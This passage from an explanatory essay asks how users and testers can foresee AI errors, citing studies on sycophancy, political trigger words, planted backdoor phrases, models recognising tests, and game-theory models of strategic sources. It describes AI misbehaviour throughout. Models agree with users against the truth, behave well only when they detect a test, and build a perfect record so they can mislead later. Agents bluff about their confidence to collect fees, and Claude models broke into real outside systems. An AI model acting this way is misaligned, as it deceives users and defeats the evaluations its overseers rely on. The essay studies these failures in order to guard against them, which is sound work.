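so a model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. They then compared these difficulties with the things people use to judge how hard a question is, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of steps in the solution. Most of the rank correlations were close to zero. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another.

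School grade and number of steps are poor measures of how often people fail, so these results may exaggerate the difference. Studies that measured human performance directly found a weak correlation with model performance. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared success rates on 400 visual puzzles and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used newspaper word puzzles with 10,000 human solvers each and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. Difficulty ratings can correlate with model performance about as strongly as measured human performance does. *RIDE* (2025) gave 2,000 maths questions to 35 models and found a correlation of 0.34 with ratings meant to reflect how hard competition questions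 are for people.

A correlation of 0.3 is not much use to someone with a single question. If both kinds of difficulty follow a bell curve, a question from the easier half for people has about a 60% chance of being in the easier half for the model, compared with 50% by chance. Other models are a better guide, with correlations between models ranging from 0.49 to 0.82 on the visual puzzles.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the order of difficulty for models largely matched the order for people, though how closely varied widely between subjects and tests. The match may also weaken as models reason for longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues used the internal activity of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to estimate how likely it was to solve each of a set of problems from school maths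 competitions. The correlation between these estimates and the difficulty for students was about 0.65 when the model reasoned briefly and about 0.45 when it reasoned at length.

Disagreement among human experts is a poor warning that a model will err. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well AI marks pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between the questions that human markers disagree on and the questions that models mark badly.

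### Similar mistakes in different places

People and models tend to fail on different puzzles, but they often make the same sort of mistake. Each puzzle that LeGris and colleagues used shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. For each correct rule, the researchers started with a short program already written by a person or a language model. They had a language model propose small edits to the program, and kept the edited versions that produced a wrong answer some person or model had actually given. A few edits reproduced about half of the human errors they studied, and between 52% and 63% of the errors made by two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

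In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Picking the wrong feature was the most common kind of error among both people and models. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle, but the classifiers did little better than chance with the models that outscored people. A user may therefore find such an error easy to understand, but he could not have predicted it from how hard the puzzle looked. It may also be the error he would have made himself, in which case he won't notice it.

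In everyday reasoning, people and models may go wrong on the same questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that both could correctly complete a sentence about soup getting warmer but failed on a related one about soup getting colder on a table. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and format, the answers of one model, Gemma-4-12b, matched individual people's answers about as well as people's answers matched each other. A user's own hesitation could be a useful warning on questions like these.

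An error doesn't always reveal which subject a model is weak in. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorted wrong answers by cause and found that about 44% of the errors in one group of reasoning tests were mistakes that had little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculations, miscounts and missing parts of the answer. The causes also differed between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was more prone to faulty logic, and Mixtral 8x22b to miscalculation. If a model calculates a dose wrongly because it is bad at arithmetic, a doctor might conclude that it is weak on medicine, but it may also make mistakes in accounting.

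### Predicting failure from the question

Rating the questions themselves gives better predictions of when a model will err. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning a question demands and how unusual it is. They also recorded how easy it would be to guess the answer. For each of 15 models, they used these ratings to train a simple statistical predictor of whether the model would answer correctly.

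One way to judge a predictor is to measure how often it gives a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong. The model's average accuracy scores 50% on this measure, since it gives every question the same chance. The ratings scored 84%. When Zhou and colleagues tested the predictor on benchmarks that weren't in its training data, the score fell to 75%. The lower figure is probably the better guide for ordinary users, whose questions don't come from any benchmark.

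More specific clues can help with particular kinds of question. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, studied phrases that a model may take too literally, such as "Washington" when it means the American government. They used the probability a model assigns to each word of a sentence to predict whether it would misread the sentence. This worked better than standard measures, such as the words' average probability, which often detected none of the larger models' errors on the hardest tests. The improvement was greatest for small models, and even the larger models tested were small by current standards.

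Errors may become harder to foresee as models improve. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a maths problem from its internal activity before it began to answer. As they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but their simplest predictor's score fell from 78% to 64%. A more flexible predictor still scored 76% at high effort, while the score of one that used only the words of the question fell from 68% to 58%. However, this evidence comes from a single model at different settings, and Zhou and colleagues' results partly conflict with it, since some of the weakest models were the hardest to predict.

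Ordinary users who can't inspect a model's internal activity or train a predictor of its errors can still judge roughly how unusual a question is and how much specialist knowledge it requires. This seems a better use of their time than asking whether a person would find the question hard.

### Calibration within groups

A source that gives a probability for each answer can mislead everyone who uses it, even if its probabilities are accurate overall. Suppose an assistant answers 300 questions on history and 300 on law, and says it is either 90% or 60% sure of each answer.

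| Stated probability | History | Law | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 of 200 right (100%) | 160 of 200 right (80%) | 360 of 400 right (90%) |
| 60% | 80 of 100 right (80%) | 40 of 100 right (40%) | 120 of 200 right (60%) |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated over all 600 answers, but a historian who believes its percentages will always trust its answers too little, and a lawyer who does so will always trust them too much.

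Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration out of concern for fairness. If a bank predicted that everyone in a poor community had that community's average chance of repaying a loan, its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to the residents who were almost certain to repay.

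The standard starts from a chosen collection of groups of claims, which may overlap. A source is multicalibrated to within α if, in every group, the share of true claims among those it gives probability *v* is within α of *v*. (The full definition allows a few exceptions, because some sets of claims are too small to judge.) The assistant in the table fails for both history and law if α is 5 percentage points.

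Hébert-Johnson and colleagues achieve multicalibration by finding a group and a stated probability where the predictions are off, moving those predictions towards the observed frequency, and repeating this until they find no more. This would lower the assistant's stated 90% to 80% on law and raise it to 100% on history. A correction for one group can disturb another that overlaps with it, but each correction brings the predictions overall closer to the true probabilities, so the process eventually ends.

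The collection of groups can be very large. With 30 yes-or-no features of a question, such as whether it mentions a date, there are 438,480 ways to define a group by four of them. The number of checked answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so covering all of these groups takes about three times as many checked answers as covering the 60 groups defined by one feature each. Small groups require many more checked answers, because few of the answers fall into them.

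No source can be expected to be calibrated in every possible group of answers. One such group is the answers that turn out wrong, and a source could be calibrated on it only by knowing in advance which answers those were. The guarantee therefore covers only groups that the chosen features can define in advance.

Nobody may think to test a group that matters. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) asked models to count the items in lists. Several, including versions of Qwen and Gemma, were 24 to 40 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 or 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 or 15. Llama 70B showed the opposite pattern, and OLMo showed no reliable difference. A careful tester might group the lists by length or subject, but probably not by whether the number of items is odd. If no feature records that, an assistant can meet the standard for every group in the collection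 and still be far too confident about lists with an odd number of items. Features of the question will also miss any error that depends on who is asking.

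## Testing for errors that only some contexts trigger

The probability that a language model gives a particular answer depends on the question and on the rest of its input, which includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation and anything the user has mentioned about themselves. The same question can therefore get a true answer in one conversation and a false one in another.

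Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced inside models how a user's stated opinion changes the answer. Early in processing, before the model retrieves the relevant fact, the opinion reaches the position in the text where the answer will begin and biases what the model retrieves. A few components carry the opinion there, and disabling them made the models agree with users much less while leaving their factual accuracy largely intact. Asking only "Are you sure?" works through different components, which suppress the original correct answer.

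The user's opinion is the best-studied trigger. Answers can also change in response to the apparent identity of the user or of someone the user quotes, politically sensitive words, the language of the question, and signs that someone is testing the model. A person who controls some of the training data can also plant a trigger by teaching the model to behave normally unless a particular phrase appears. The phrase can be unrelated to the task, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, so it is very hard to guess.

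### Agreement at the expense of truth

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user at the expense of truth. Training can encourage it because the people who rate answers tend to like agreement. *PARROT* (2025) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 paired comparisons of answers, in which an answer was about 6% more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's beliefs.

The simplest test adds a sentence such as "I believe the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, where B is wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. A raw agreement rate can overstate the effect because a model might have chosen some of those wrong answers without the added sentence.

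Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, avoided this problem by first asking each question without any added opinion. They then repeated the question with a sentence attributing one wrong option to a subject expert, most people, another AI assistant or a student. The table shows how often each model switched to that option after first answering correctly.

| Model | Another AI | Student | Most people | Expert |
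|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 34.7% | 20.4% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 66.0% |

The test used 5,000 questions in five languages. The models had to reply with a single letter and, where possible, without extended reasoning, so the rates may not apply to ordinary conversation. Some of the first answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models got only about half the questions right. Ravikiran and Vohra didn't measure how often a model would switch to the same wrong option without being pushed, so the smallest figures may not show any effect of pushing.

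Their results also show that a model's agreement is weak evidence once the user has mentioned an expert. The models picked the expert's supposed choice 84.9% of the time when it was correct and 52.4% of the time when it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.849/0.524, or about 1.6, so the model's agreement should raise a user's confidence in the expert's answer from 50% to only about 62%.

Following an expert is often sensible. *BASIL* (2025) points out that the sentence a tester adds may be valid evidence, so changing the answer can be rational. One way to test whether it is rational is to vary the source's stated reliability. When Ravikiran and Vohra attributed the wrong option to a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, Gemma switched in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases. Qwen switched in about 27% of cases at all three levels.

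In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models hints from a professor, a friend or a dog ("My dog thinks the answer is B"). They collected hundreds of answers to each question, with and without the hint. On average, a hint from a given source multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about the same factor whether the model gave that answer 10% or 90% of the time without the hint. If the factor is 3, for example, a probability of 10% rises to 25%, one of 50% to 75%, and one of 90% to 96%. The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had nearly the same.

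On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so its hint shouldn't affect the model's answer. A hint from a source that is never right should make the suggested answer less likely. In both cases, the two models that Guo and colleagues tested became substantially more likely to give the suggested answer. That can't be a rational response to evidence, although much larger models may do better.

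### Giving in and correcting a mistake

When a user pushes back on an answer, the model may be right to change it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one, from progressive sycophancy, a change from an incorrect answer to a correct one. Progressive sycophancy is not clearly an error.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured the effect of pushback on eleven models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model first judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. The researchers then replayed the conversation with one added line from the user and asked for the verdict again. As a control, they replayed it with that line deleted, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. Over 240 stories, the added line increased changes of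 verdict by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, rankings by sensitivity to opinions and by sensitivity to challenges were almost uncorrelated. Users therefore can't tell from a single sycophancy score which model is safer for them, since that depends on whether they tend to argue for their own view or just ask whether the model is sure.

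The effect of a contrary opinion also depends on how consistently the model had judged the story before. Huang and Zhang had each model judge every story 21 times beforehand. The effect was about 40 points larger on stories where at least four of the 21 verdicts differed from the rest than on stories where all 21 agreed. For Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten stories it had judged least consistently, but still 17.5 points on those where all 21 verdicts agreed.

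The stories have no agreed right answers, so Huang and Zhang repeated the test on arithmetic problems. Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under most polite forms of pushback. The great majority of replies with working reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated a contrary opinion. When it showed no working, it switched 98% of the time. Counting changed answers would make both models look sycophantic, though pushback made Sonnet more accurate and Haiku less accurate.

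### Political trigger words

Some models refuse to discuss certain political subjects. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models help to spread propaganda, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of requests based on factually grounded criticism of China, such as the statement that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Users can see that a refusal leaves something out, but they may not notice when an answer is slanted. Whether they get a slanted answer can depend on the language they use. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that, of eight models that answered questions sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party factually in English, six refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese.

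A model's answers can also depend on which company runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of other, mostly Western models, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference.

A political word might also affect a task that has nothing to do with politics. The main evidence for this is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied only the system prompt, which described who the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt. Without trigger words, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control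 system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 programs. If the baseline rests on the same number, chance alone would produce a rise of that size about 1.5% of the time, so about two of 120 descriptions with no real effect would show one. CrowdStrike also reports that code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, which is harder to explain by chance. Another language model judged the code. On 85 programs that a person had also scored, it was 91% accurate at deciding whether the code was vulnerable. But code written for a Tibetan bank may mention Tibet, so the word could also have influenced the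 judge.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations that affect other tasks. Earlier CrowdStrike figures, reported in The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, fit this explanation fairly well. The rate of flawed code rose from about 23% to more than 42% when the project was for the Islamic State, which has negative associations far beyond China.

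An independent attempt to reproduce the effect failed. gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried several methods, described in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. In one experiment, their grader rated about 85% of the programs vulnerable even without trigger words, which left little room for an increase. They had no background in security, and CrowdStrike had not published many details of its method, so the failure doesn't show that the effect is absent.

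Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, tested non-political contexts such as hospitals and nuclear plants. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of programs written from generic prompts, 13.2% when only the terminology changed, and 11.4% when the prompt described the industry in full. None of these differences was statistically significant, which suggests that mentioning an industry doesn't normally make code less secure. However, they did not test political words, so CrowdStrike's result remains a plausible but unconfirmed example of a context-triggered error.

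### What 3,000 clean tests can miss

Suppose a tester tries a model on 3,000 prompts and finds no errors. If the model errs on a share *p* of prompts like these, the probability of *n* error-free results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives an upper bound of 0.1% for 3,000 tests. The bound is much higher for small tests. The 21 identical verdicts in Huang and Zhang's experiment, for example, are compatible with a model that would give the opposite verdict up to 13% of the time.

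Now suppose that the model always errs when a certain trigger is present and never otherwise. If the trigger occurs in 1 test prompt in 10,000, the probability that none of the 3,000 prompts contained it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74.

The most likely result is a perfect score. If the trigger occurs in 1 prompt in 50 in actual use, users will see an error rate of 2%, twenty times the bound.

The 0.1% bound is correct for prompts like those in the test, where the error rate is 0.01%, but users send different prompts. Running more tests of the same kind would be inefficient, since the tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If he drew prompts from actual use, he would need only 149.

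A clean result is also weak evidence that the model has no such trigger. A tester who initially thought there was a 10% chance of one should lower that only to about 7.6% after 3,000 error-free answers, because a model with the trigger would pass 74% of the time.

### Varying the context

A tester who suspects that a particular detail triggers errors, such as the user's nationality or profession, can ask the same question several times and change only that detail. This works even if the tester doesn't know the right answer, because if the detail should make no difference and the answer changes, at least one of the answers is wrong.

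A tester has to repeat each version, because answers also vary by chance. On some of Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time even when the user had not pushed back. Small effects take many repetitions to detect, so someone who asks a question twice will notice only large ones. A tester needs roughly 400 programs with the trigger and 400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flawed code from 19% to 27%.

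Once a tester knows which context to test, the rule of three becomes useful again. If 300 prompts that mention Tibet produce no errors, the error rate in that context is probably below 1%. If such prompts make up 2% of use, their errors probably add less than 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate.

Varying the context can't reveal a trigger that nobody thinks to test, so it is a poor defence against planted phrases. It also misses errors tied to the subject itself, because the answer is wrong in every context. And a changed answer isn't always an error, because the detail that was varied may be relevant. For example, a doctor and a patient may need different advice about the same drug.

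### Taking one's own opinion out

Users can avoid one trigger by leaving their opinion out of the question. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. They gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two language models scored the replies for sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to the questions scored close to zero. Replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher on average, and the scores rose with the certainty the user expressed.

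Part of that gap was probably inevitable, since a plain question contains no opinion to agree with. The effect of certainty is more informative, because the versions that differ in certainty all make the same claim. But the questions have no clear answers, so the experiment measured how agreeable the replies were, not how often they were false.

Dubois and colleagues then compared remedies. The most effective one used one model to turn the user's statement into a question and passed only the question to a second model, which answered it. Asking a single model to do both steps helped less, perhaps because the original statement was still in its context. Both methods worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" made little difference.

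A request can also imply an opinion. *BrokenMath* (2025) took problems from mathematics competitions, altered them to make false theorems and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best of the models tested, accepted the false theorem 29% of the time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models still frequently claim to prove false statements, even though GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Asking whether a statement is true is safer than asking for a proof.

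Leaving an opinion out withholds evidence from the model, and sometimes that evidence is good, such as when an expert has picked the right answer. But the user still has the evidence and can combine it with the model's answer himself, without counting it twice. If he wants to know how strongly his opinion affects the model, he can ask once with it and once without, in separate conversations.

### Testing on real use

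CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it. A random sample of real prompts contains each trigger about as often as users encounter it, including triggers that nobody has thought of. The sample has to keep the whole context, including the system prompt and the earlier conversation, because a question copied into an empty chat window may lose its trigger.

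An error rate measured on a sample from all users can be wrong for one of them. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 customers who each send the same number of prompts, and errors are triggered by a mention of Tibet, which appears in one company's system prompt. A random sample of 3,000 prompts will probably include none from that company, but the trigger is present every time the company uses the assistant, so it needs to test the assistant on its own prompts.

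Real prompts also don't come with correct answers, so someone has to find them, which takes a lot of work. A trigger phrase that somebody planted for later use may never appear in the sample.

### When the model can recognise a test

All of these methods assume that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. Suppose it errs on a share *e* of prompts when it doesn't recognise a test and never errs when it does. If it recognises a share *d* of the tests, the error rate the tester sees is (1 − d) × e. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the error rate in use is therefore not 0.1% but

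0.1% / (1 − d).

If the model recognises 95% of tests, the bound rises to 2%, and at 99% it rises to 10%. If it recognises every test, finding no errors puts no limit on the error rate in use. The tester rarely knows *d*, and a model that recognises tests may not show that it does.

A model can recognize a test without intending to deceive. Anything that distinguishes tests from ordinary use can act as a trigger, such as lettered options or unusually tidy wording. The form of the reply also matters. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or no instead of a free reply, the ranking of models by their response to opinions became much more like the ranking by their response to challenges, partly because pressure made several models say "no" more often however the question was phrased.

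A model can also be dangerous when it mistakes a real situation for a test. In 2026 Anthropic reported incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then ran newer models through a simulated version of one incident. Good behaviour in such a rerun is hard to interpret, because a newer model may be safer or may just be better at recognising simulations.

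A model's ability to recognise tests weakens each method in a different way. If every version of a varied question looks like a test, the answers may agree with one another but differ from those users get. The evidence that rewording a statement as a question reduces sycophancy also comes from tests, so the benefit in real use could be larger or smaller. Real prompts are harder to recognise as tests, and Huang and Zhang cite work by Ivanov and Africa that replays them for this reason. A model can still recognise a replay, for example if a website mentioned in the conversation no longer responds.

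A better approach is to check answers the model has already given. A company can pick 100 of last month's answers at random and have someone verify them. Because the company chooses them afterwards, nothing in the original conversations could have shown which answers it would check. But some answers may already have done harm by then, and the check covers only situations that have already arisen. It would also miss a model that is still giving good answers to build a reputation it can exploit later.

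## Weighing a source that may gain by misleading

A report is strategic if it depends on what the source would achieve by making it, and not only on what is true. If an assistant gives good answers for months because a good reputation will make one bad answer more profitable, its errors are strategic, whether or not it has intentions. A listener can test for this by keeping the question and the correct answer the same, changing only what the source gains from each possible answer, and seeing whether its answer changes. For example, if a shop's AI assistant began to recommend a different hearing aid on the day the shop changed suppliers, although the best choice for the customer was still the same, its recommendations would be strategic.

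Knowing a source's aim helps a listener predict errors that nobody has seen yet. A listener who learns that an assistant promotes a brand can guess that it will also play down complaints about the brand, and that it may change its approach if customers stop responding. By contrast, learning that the word "Tibet" makes a model write worse code helps a listener predict only the errors triggered by that word.

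### Whether models lie

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that ChatGPT's falsehoods are bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations. In a passage quoted in a Language Log post of the same title, Frankfurt explains that a bullshitter may not misrepresent the facts or his beliefs about them, as a liar does. He seems to be describing the world but hides that he doesn't care whether his words are true. Hicks and colleagues think this fits ChatGPT because people designed it to produce text that looks true, and it cannot itself care about truth.

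Other researchers think that models can lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and aims to make someone accept it as true. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris when he asks the way to the capital. *Did you lie?* (2026) gives a similar definition to a model that judges conversations. Under that definition, an honest mistake is not a lie, but a true statement is a lie if the assistant believed it was false.

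A third view is that models only imitate. They can play many characters, and a false statement made in character may be no more a lie than an actor's line. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) deals with this by giving the assistant character special status. The researchers asked each question five times under ordinary "helpful assistant" instructions and kept only the questions that the assistant answered correctly. If the model then contradicted that answer while playing another character, they counted it as a lie. This makes lying measurable, but it simply stipulates that the assistant's beliefs are the model's own.

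The dispute matters because a listener may learn more from a liar than from a source that is indifferent to the truth. An indifferent source is as likely to recommend a product when it is bad as when it is good, so its recommendation, like the self-serving assistant's, is no evidence either way. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, so a listener who works out the liar's aim can sometimes infer the truth from the lie. But a patient who takes the wrong dose is no better off if the assistant was bullshitting or playing a part rather than lying. He mainly needs to know when its answers are likely to be false.

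### What an interested source can credibly say

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to send it and the listener cannot verify it before acting. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a different outcome.

Suppose an assistant advises a customer on how much to spend on a hearing aid. The right amount for him is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000, and only the assistant knows it. The assistant would like him to spend £50 more than that. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between what he spends and the amount that side prefers. If the customer believed exact figures, the assistant would add £50 to them. A customer who knew this would subtract £50, so the assistant would add £100 instead. Because each would keep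 adjusting to the other, the customer can't take any exact figure at face value.

He can believe something vaguer. An equilibrium is a pair of habits, one for each side, that neither side would gain by changing alone. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, gives the formula for a case like this one. If the speaker's bias is *b* and the ranges meet at a₁, a₂ and so on, then

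aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b,

which makes each range 4*b* wider than the one below it. With a bias of £50, at most three ranges fit between £0 and £1,000.

| What the assistant reveals | What the customer spends |
|---|---|
| The right amount is below £133 | £67 |
| It is between £133 and £467 | £300 |
| It is above £467 | £733 |

The assistant no longer gains by exaggerating, because the customer would then spend more than even the assistant wants. If the right amount is £100, the assistant would like him to spend £150. Telling the truth would lead him to spend £67, which is £83 too little for the assistant, but claiming the middle range would lead him to spend £300, which is £150 too much.

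The larger the bias, the less the customer can learn from the assistant. At a bias of £100 only two ranges remain, with the boundary at £300, and at £250 or more he learns nothing. Any smaller bias also allows what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which he learns nothing because an assistant that he always ignores has no reason to be informative.

If the assistant wants a sale whatever the customer needs, it cannot credibly tell him whether to buy, but it may still be believable about which product suits him better. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products, earns the same from either, and knows how much each is worth to a buyer who will take at most one. If the seller says which product suits the buyer better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and naming the wrong one would gain the seller nothing. A customer might therefore trust a shop's assistant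 to choose between two of its hearing aids but not to tell him whether he needs one. Wolitzky warns that this honesty may be fragile, because the seller is indifferent about what to say. A slightly higher profit on one product could decide the recommendation.

The opposite extreme from cheap talk is a setting where the listener can verify every statement, so the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as ends of a continuum. An assistant that links to a product test moves some way from cheap talk, at least for users who open the link, but it can still choose which tests to mention.

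### Why a perfect record may prove nothing

A repeat customer can punish bad advice by leaving. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then gain by using that credibility to mislead the listener.

Suppose a customer will consult an assistant 200 times, and the assistant earns £1 each time. At one consultation of its choice, it can earn an extra £50 by giving a bad recommendation, but the customer will then discover the deception and leave. The assistant earns most by giving 199 good answers and misleading him on the last occasion. If it could earn an extra £500 rather than £50 by misleading him at the 40th consultation, it would do better to mislead him then, since it would give up only £210 in later earnings (£160 in fees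 and the extra £50). In both cases, its record is perfect until it misleads him.

The customer's record-keeping can't warn him. Say he thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant is strategic, and that honest assistants always answer correctly. If a strategic one misleads him with probability *m* on each question he checks, his suspicion after *n* correct answers is

0.05(1 − m)ⁿ / [0.05(1 − m)ⁿ + 0.95].

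On low-stakes questions, where a strategic assistant has nothing to gain, *m* is zero. His suspicion is still 5% after 1,000 correct answers, because both kinds of assistant would have given them. If honest assistants make a careless mistake once in 1,000 answers and a strategic one takes more care, a perfect record should raise his suspicion to about 12.5%.

Five correct answers would tell him more if a strategic assistant would have misled him half the time on each question. They would reduce his suspicion from 5% to less than 0.2%. But being misled on such questions is harmful, and the assistant must not recognise them as a test. Starting with small stakes and raising them limits the damage. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that stakes rise in this way in a model of repeated cheap talk if the potential conflict of interest is large, although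 in their model it is the listener who knows how large the conflict is. Correct answers at small stakes still reveal little about whether a source is waiting for large stakes before it misleads.

### The Confidence Game

An assistant can also mislead people about how likely it is to be right. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a two-round game in which an AI agent earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. In each round, a new task arrives and the agent privately learns how likely it is to succeed, which in the experiments is 85% for an easy task and 15% for a hard one. The agent reports high or low confidence, and the user either delegates the task or does it himself. The user's payoffs are as follows.

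| | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| User does it himself | 0.50 | Never happens |
| User delegates | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The agent charges a fee of 0.10, which it keeps even if it fails. Delegating is worthwhile for the user only if the chance of success is above 60%, so with an honest agent, the user would delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones.

The user is unsure about the agent's honesty and ability. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most fees over the two rounds. The share of tasks that are easy is 80% for an able agent and 20% for a less able one. The user always sees the report, but he sees how well the agent does only if he delegates, so an agent that talks him out of delegating leaves no evidence of failure.

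In the last round a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it reports high confidence on every task. Suppose the user thinks the agent is as likely to be able as not, which makes half of all tasks easy. If he also thinks it is 50% likely to be honest, then out of 100 tasks he expects high reports on all 50 easy ones and on 25 hard ones. Tasks with a high report succeed 62% of the time, so he delegates them. If he thinks it is only 30% likely to be honest, he expects 35 bluffs, the success rate falls to 56%, and he does everything himself. In general, a high report is worth acting on if

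P(easy) / P(hard and strategic) ≥ (0.60 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 1.8.

Arghal and colleagues call the beliefs that meet this condition the region of conditional trust, because the user can delegate after a high report and refuse after a low one. All other beliefs form the region of distrust, where he never delegates. Part of the region of conditional trust is a region of blind trust, where he is so confident of the agent's ability that he may delegate regardless of what it reports. An able agent succeeds on 71% of its tasks overall, so a user who is certain that the agent is able can do well while ignoring its reports.

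### Why honest reporting unravels

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, even though a strategic agent has a reputation to protect in the first. Suppose every agent reported honestly and the user knew it. He would take every high report to mean an easy task and attribute any failure to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee, and keep its reputation for honesty even if it failed.

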